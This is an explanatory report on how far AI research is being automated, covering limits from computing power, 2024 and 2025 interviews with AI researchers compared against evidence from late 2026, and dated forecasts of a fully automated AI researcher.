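Research that advanced only as fast as its hardware would still advance quickly, because the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Local opposition can add delays, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

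The opposing argument is that better researchers need less computing power for each discovery. They can discard weak ideas before testing them, design one experiment to answer several questions, or use small models to predict how large ones would behave. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether limits on computing power would prevent an explosive acceleration.

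Small trials could save a lot of compute. In the earlier example, ten of 100 ideas would work, and the laboratory has enough compute for ten full-size trials. If a small trial takes a hundredth of the compute, the laboratory can test every idea with the compute for one full-size trial and use the other nine full-size trials on ideas that pass. If 80% of the good ideas pass and only 10% of the bad ones do, 17 ideas pass and eight of them are good. Nine full-size trials then find about four good ideas on average, compared with one for ten trials picked at random. If good and bad ideas pass equally often, the small trials don't help, and the laboratory finds slightly less than one good idea on average.

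A single improvement of this sort might not remove the limit for long. Whitfill and Wu show that a laboratory able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but that this one-time gain doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating. To change that, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. To find out whether they do, a company has to run some large experiments, including a few on ideas that failed the small trial, even though these use the most of its limited computing power.

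## What did researchers predict, and how have the predictions fared?

In 2024, AI researchers predicted mostly correctly which parts of their work AI systems would take over first, but most of them expected it to happen more slowly than it has. Forecasts that give a date for what comes next range from 2028 to 2047, partly because forecasters define automation very differently.

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

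In interviews that Epoch AI published in August 2024, Owen asked eight researchers and engineers what their work consisted of and how much of it AI would do within five years. Most said that forming hypotheses and planning were crucial but quick, while engineering took up much of their time. One said that debugging, if it includes everything after the code first fails, took up about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component.

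All eight expected coding and debugging to be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Owen rated each kind of task by how easy it looked to automate, and the table compares these ratings with what was known by late 2026.

| Task | Rating in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Did the rating hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Easier | AI writes at least three quarters of new code at three large developers | Yes |
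| Debugging | Easier | Claude traced a crash in two hours that would have taken a person days | Mostly |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of such tasks, but nobody has published how many faults they miss | Probably |
| Speeding up code, improving datasets | Unclear | Very large gains in speed, mixed results with data | Speed came early; data is undecided |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Epoch AI puts launching runs at level 4 and allocating compute at level 1 | The task split in two |
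| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Claude often improved on researchers' weak choices, but rarely on their strong ones | Undecided |
| Choosing research directions | Harder | People still do this at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, so far |
| Analysing results | Harder | Agents gave up on ideas after small, inconclusive tests | Yes, so far |

The prediction about debugging is only "mostly" right because bugs differ so much. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. One of Owen's interviewees had predicted that bugs that produce wrong results without an error message would be much harder to find.

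The interviewees deserve only part of the credit for this record. Programmers already used coding assistants widely in 2024, so coding was a safe guess. The prediction about choosing research directions has held up partly because hardly anyone has tested how well AI systems do it.

Their explanations of what makes a task hard have held up less well. They expected open-ended planning to be harder to automate. One interviewee's example was telling an agent that a model scores 75% on a test and leaving it to find a way to reach 80%. Agents now do something close to this in PostTrainBench and AutoLab, because they can use the score to check whether each change helped. Choosing a method has been less of an obstacle than the lack of a score is in other tasks.

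A worry about reliability has proved more accurate. If an agent tests a new design and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake. The agents in the Kirgis experiment had the same problem interpreting their own results.

Three interviewees also thought that agents might need too much computing power and companies might prefer to use it for experiments. At OpenAI, however, the share of research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months of 2026.

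### How much of the work by 2029?

The eight disagreed far more about the amount of automation than about its order.

| Outlook | Interviewees | What they expected within five years | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2 | Help with easier programming, but little with research | Probably too low already |
| Somewhat optimistic | 4 | Better assistants, but few fully automated tasks | Depends on what "fully" means |
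| Extremely optimistic | 2 | Agents that write code and run experiments from plain-language requests | Agents often work this way, but nobody has measured the share of hours |

One of the pessimists interviewed called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an optimistic upper limit. He et al. estimated a gain of 46% at an ordinary software company by April 2026, and Redwood Research guessed 55% at Anthropic. Both figures are uncertain, but they are close to the limit with three years to go. However, the limit applies only to AI that helps a person who is still doing the work, not to agents that work alone. The interviewee said the real question was when AI would replace labour instead of assisting it.

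Whether the middle group's prediction was right depends on which level of automation counts. Epoch AI's 2026 ratings put no task at level 5, full autonomy, so the prediction of "few fully automated tasks" has held so far. But they put several tasks at level 4, where AI leads, which goes beyond the better assistance the group predicted.

The two most optimistic interviewees described their work in ways that suggested agents could automate at least half of it. Anthropic's figure of 26% doesn't test this, because it measures how much work Claude leads, not how many hours people save. Another interviewee said that an agent able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. By Amdahl's law, a person freed from those hours would get 2.5 times as much done. Estimates for Anthropic's staff range from about 1.5 to 4 times as much, so the evidence doesn't yet show whether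 the prediction was right.

### What if a company had 900 times the labour?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much mental work. The copies would run on additional chips, while the supply of chips for experiments would grow only as fast as before.

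Most of the five researchers expected experiments to become the main limit. The table gives their estimates of how much faster AI would progress and how much time the copies would save by running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
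| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a decade | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over a decade | 15 to 20% |

Small experiments would bring a very large gain according to the researcher with the highest overall estimate, and almost none according to the researcher with the lowest. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. One thought improvements to algorithms would become harder to find once the easy ones had been found. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the Transformer, within three to ten years.

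In the equal-weights formula for labour and computing power, 900 times as much labour on the same chips raises output twentyfold if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.93. Even the most optimistic estimate is therefore consistent with an elasticity below 1, which means extra labour can't fully make up for scarce chips.

Nobody can test these estimates directly until a company automates all its research, but the lowest already looks doubtful. Researcher 1 expected full automation to make the next three years of progress only 1.5 times as fast. METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with people still doing much of the work, although more chips and staff may explain part of that speedup. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

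### Why the same evidence leaves experts divided

At the July 2025 workshop in Georgetown, participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process of automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but the research yields too little to keep the acceleration going, and abilities level off.
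- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns some of the tasks, and these limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they stay central even if progress is fast.

All four allow for a long period in which AI does more and more of the work, so Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% fits any of them. Someone who expects an explosion can argue that each newly automated task will help automate the next. A sceptic can answer that the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to specify and check, so faster progress on them only means reaching the hard ones sooner.

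Apparent weaknesses can also be interpreted in two ways. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One side could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could blame poor software tools and expect quick improvement.

As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest ranking research tasks by level and tracking how quickly AI systems move up. The levels, from lowest to highest, are engineering, running experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. The workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Researchers have since tested ideation. By late 2026, AI systems did well at engineering and at experiments with a fixed goal, but much less well at ideation. There is still no good test of strategy, so a company could automate it with little warning to outsiders.

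### Milestones that 25 researchers named

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally completes whole research cycles alone. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of these expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

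Researchers disagreed about whether current methods can produce AI that matches human researchers. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 12 of the 21 who addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI reached that level. Others thought AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

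Company researchers have watched progress firsthand, and some said that earlier objections had turned out to be wrong. But people who believe in the technology are more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in high expectations. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the counts are approximate because the team used Claude to classify the interviewees' positions.

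The milestones that interviewees named are easier to check than their general outlooks.

| Milestone named in 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Reached, according to press reports of METR's November results |
| An agent trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost alone | Close: agents have post-trained models with up to about 4 billion |
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code without an error | Reached for machine-checked proofs, unclear for ordinary software |
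| AI finds a way to make pre-training much more efficient | Not clearly reached: AlphaEvolve's published saving on Gemini was 1% |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar areas | Some progress |

The researcher who named the 40-hour horizon thought reaching it might take five more doublings, at about four months each. That would have put it in spring 2027, so it seems to have arrived about half a year early. But METR used a new set of tasks, so the two measurements may not be fully comparable.

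The researcher who named more efficient pre-training expected it within one or two years, so by autumn 2027 at the latest. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. Several interviewees considered that skill the main obstacle, but it is unclear whether the AI systems' advantage extends to new fields.

Field also counts top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, among the milestones passed since the interviews. But Field and colleagues date OpenAI's gold-medal result to August 2025, the month the interviews began, so it provides little evidence of how well the researchers could forecast.

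The interviewees also predicted what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected public release, and the rest expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. Anthropic took an in-between approach when it limited its strongest available model's abilities in frontier AI research.

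### What would make a dated forecast come true?

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites forecasts by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives forecast dates for an "automated coder". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a slower forecast from a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers.

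| Forecaster | Date | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2028 | A "true automated AI researcher" |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 | AI research with no human involvement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Mid-2028, as a median | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Mid-2028, by tentative extrapolation | AI completes research projects that last months |
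| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 | AI does every job better and more cheaply than people |

Whether OpenAI's earlier forecast came true depends on what "autonomous" means. According to Lermen, Pachocki predicted an "autonomous AI research intern" by late 2026. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September works under human direction, and people often had to intervene. OpenAI met the date by its own definition, but not by the ordinary meaning of "autonomous". The 2028 goal could lead to the same dispute unless OpenAI says beforehand how much human help is acceptable.

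Clark's forecast has the strictest condition of those about AI research. It would fail if a single person still approved each large training run, even if AI did everything else. Whether it comes true therefore depends on what companies choose to hand over as well as on what AI can do.

The automated coder milestone is easier to reach than it may sound, because engineers can still be useful when AI reaches it. Suppose a company's engineers produce 1 unit of software without AI and 4 units with it. If AI could produce 1.2 units without the engineers, the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, although together they produce far more. The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company has to make this choice. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier, and a later update from the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly closer again.

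The forecast about months-long projects fits the trend in time horizons. Starting from about 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months gives roughly 1,900 hours by July 2028, or about eleven months of full-time work. Even the older seven-month doubling time gives nearly two months of work. But these horizons are for clean tasks and a 50% success rate, so a laboratory that needed reliable results on vaguer projects would have to wait longer.

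The survey's date of 2047 covers every job, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts about AI research. Owen cites a date of 2044, from the same line of research, for automating all of an AI researcher's tasks, but notes that this date also strictly refers to a broader kind of machine intelligence. Answers varied with the wording of the question, and individual predictions ranged from years to centuries.

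The survey's respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune an open language model on its own by 2028. Agents had already done most of this in PostTrainBench by early 2026. About half of all events should happen before their 50% date if the forecasts are well calibrated, so one early success doesn't show that the respondents were too cautious about the rest.

Some warnings give no date. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The statement also doesn't define its terms, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

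### Where forecasters agree

Forecasters broadly agree that AI will take over coding, debugging and well-defined experiments before it takes over choosing research directions, but they disagree about how long the gap will last. Some expect it to be short because they think models' judgement will improve with further training, as their other skills have. Others expect a long gap, pointing out that even experienced researchers can't reliably recognise an important idea in advance, so it is hard to create examples from which a model could learn. Forecasters also disagree about whether small experiments can replace large ones, which accounts for much of the disagreement among Forethought's interviewees.

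Predictions also differ on how readily AI research can be automated compared with other jobs. Owen reports that the surveyed researchers tended to consider it one of the harder occupations to automate fully. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate it before most other work, because it is mainly digital, often has clear measures of success, and gives the companies a competitive advantage. Both views could be right if the first is only about full automation. AI could do most of an AI researcher's work before it does most of an accountant's, but a person might still have to choose the research projects long after the accountant's job is fully automated.
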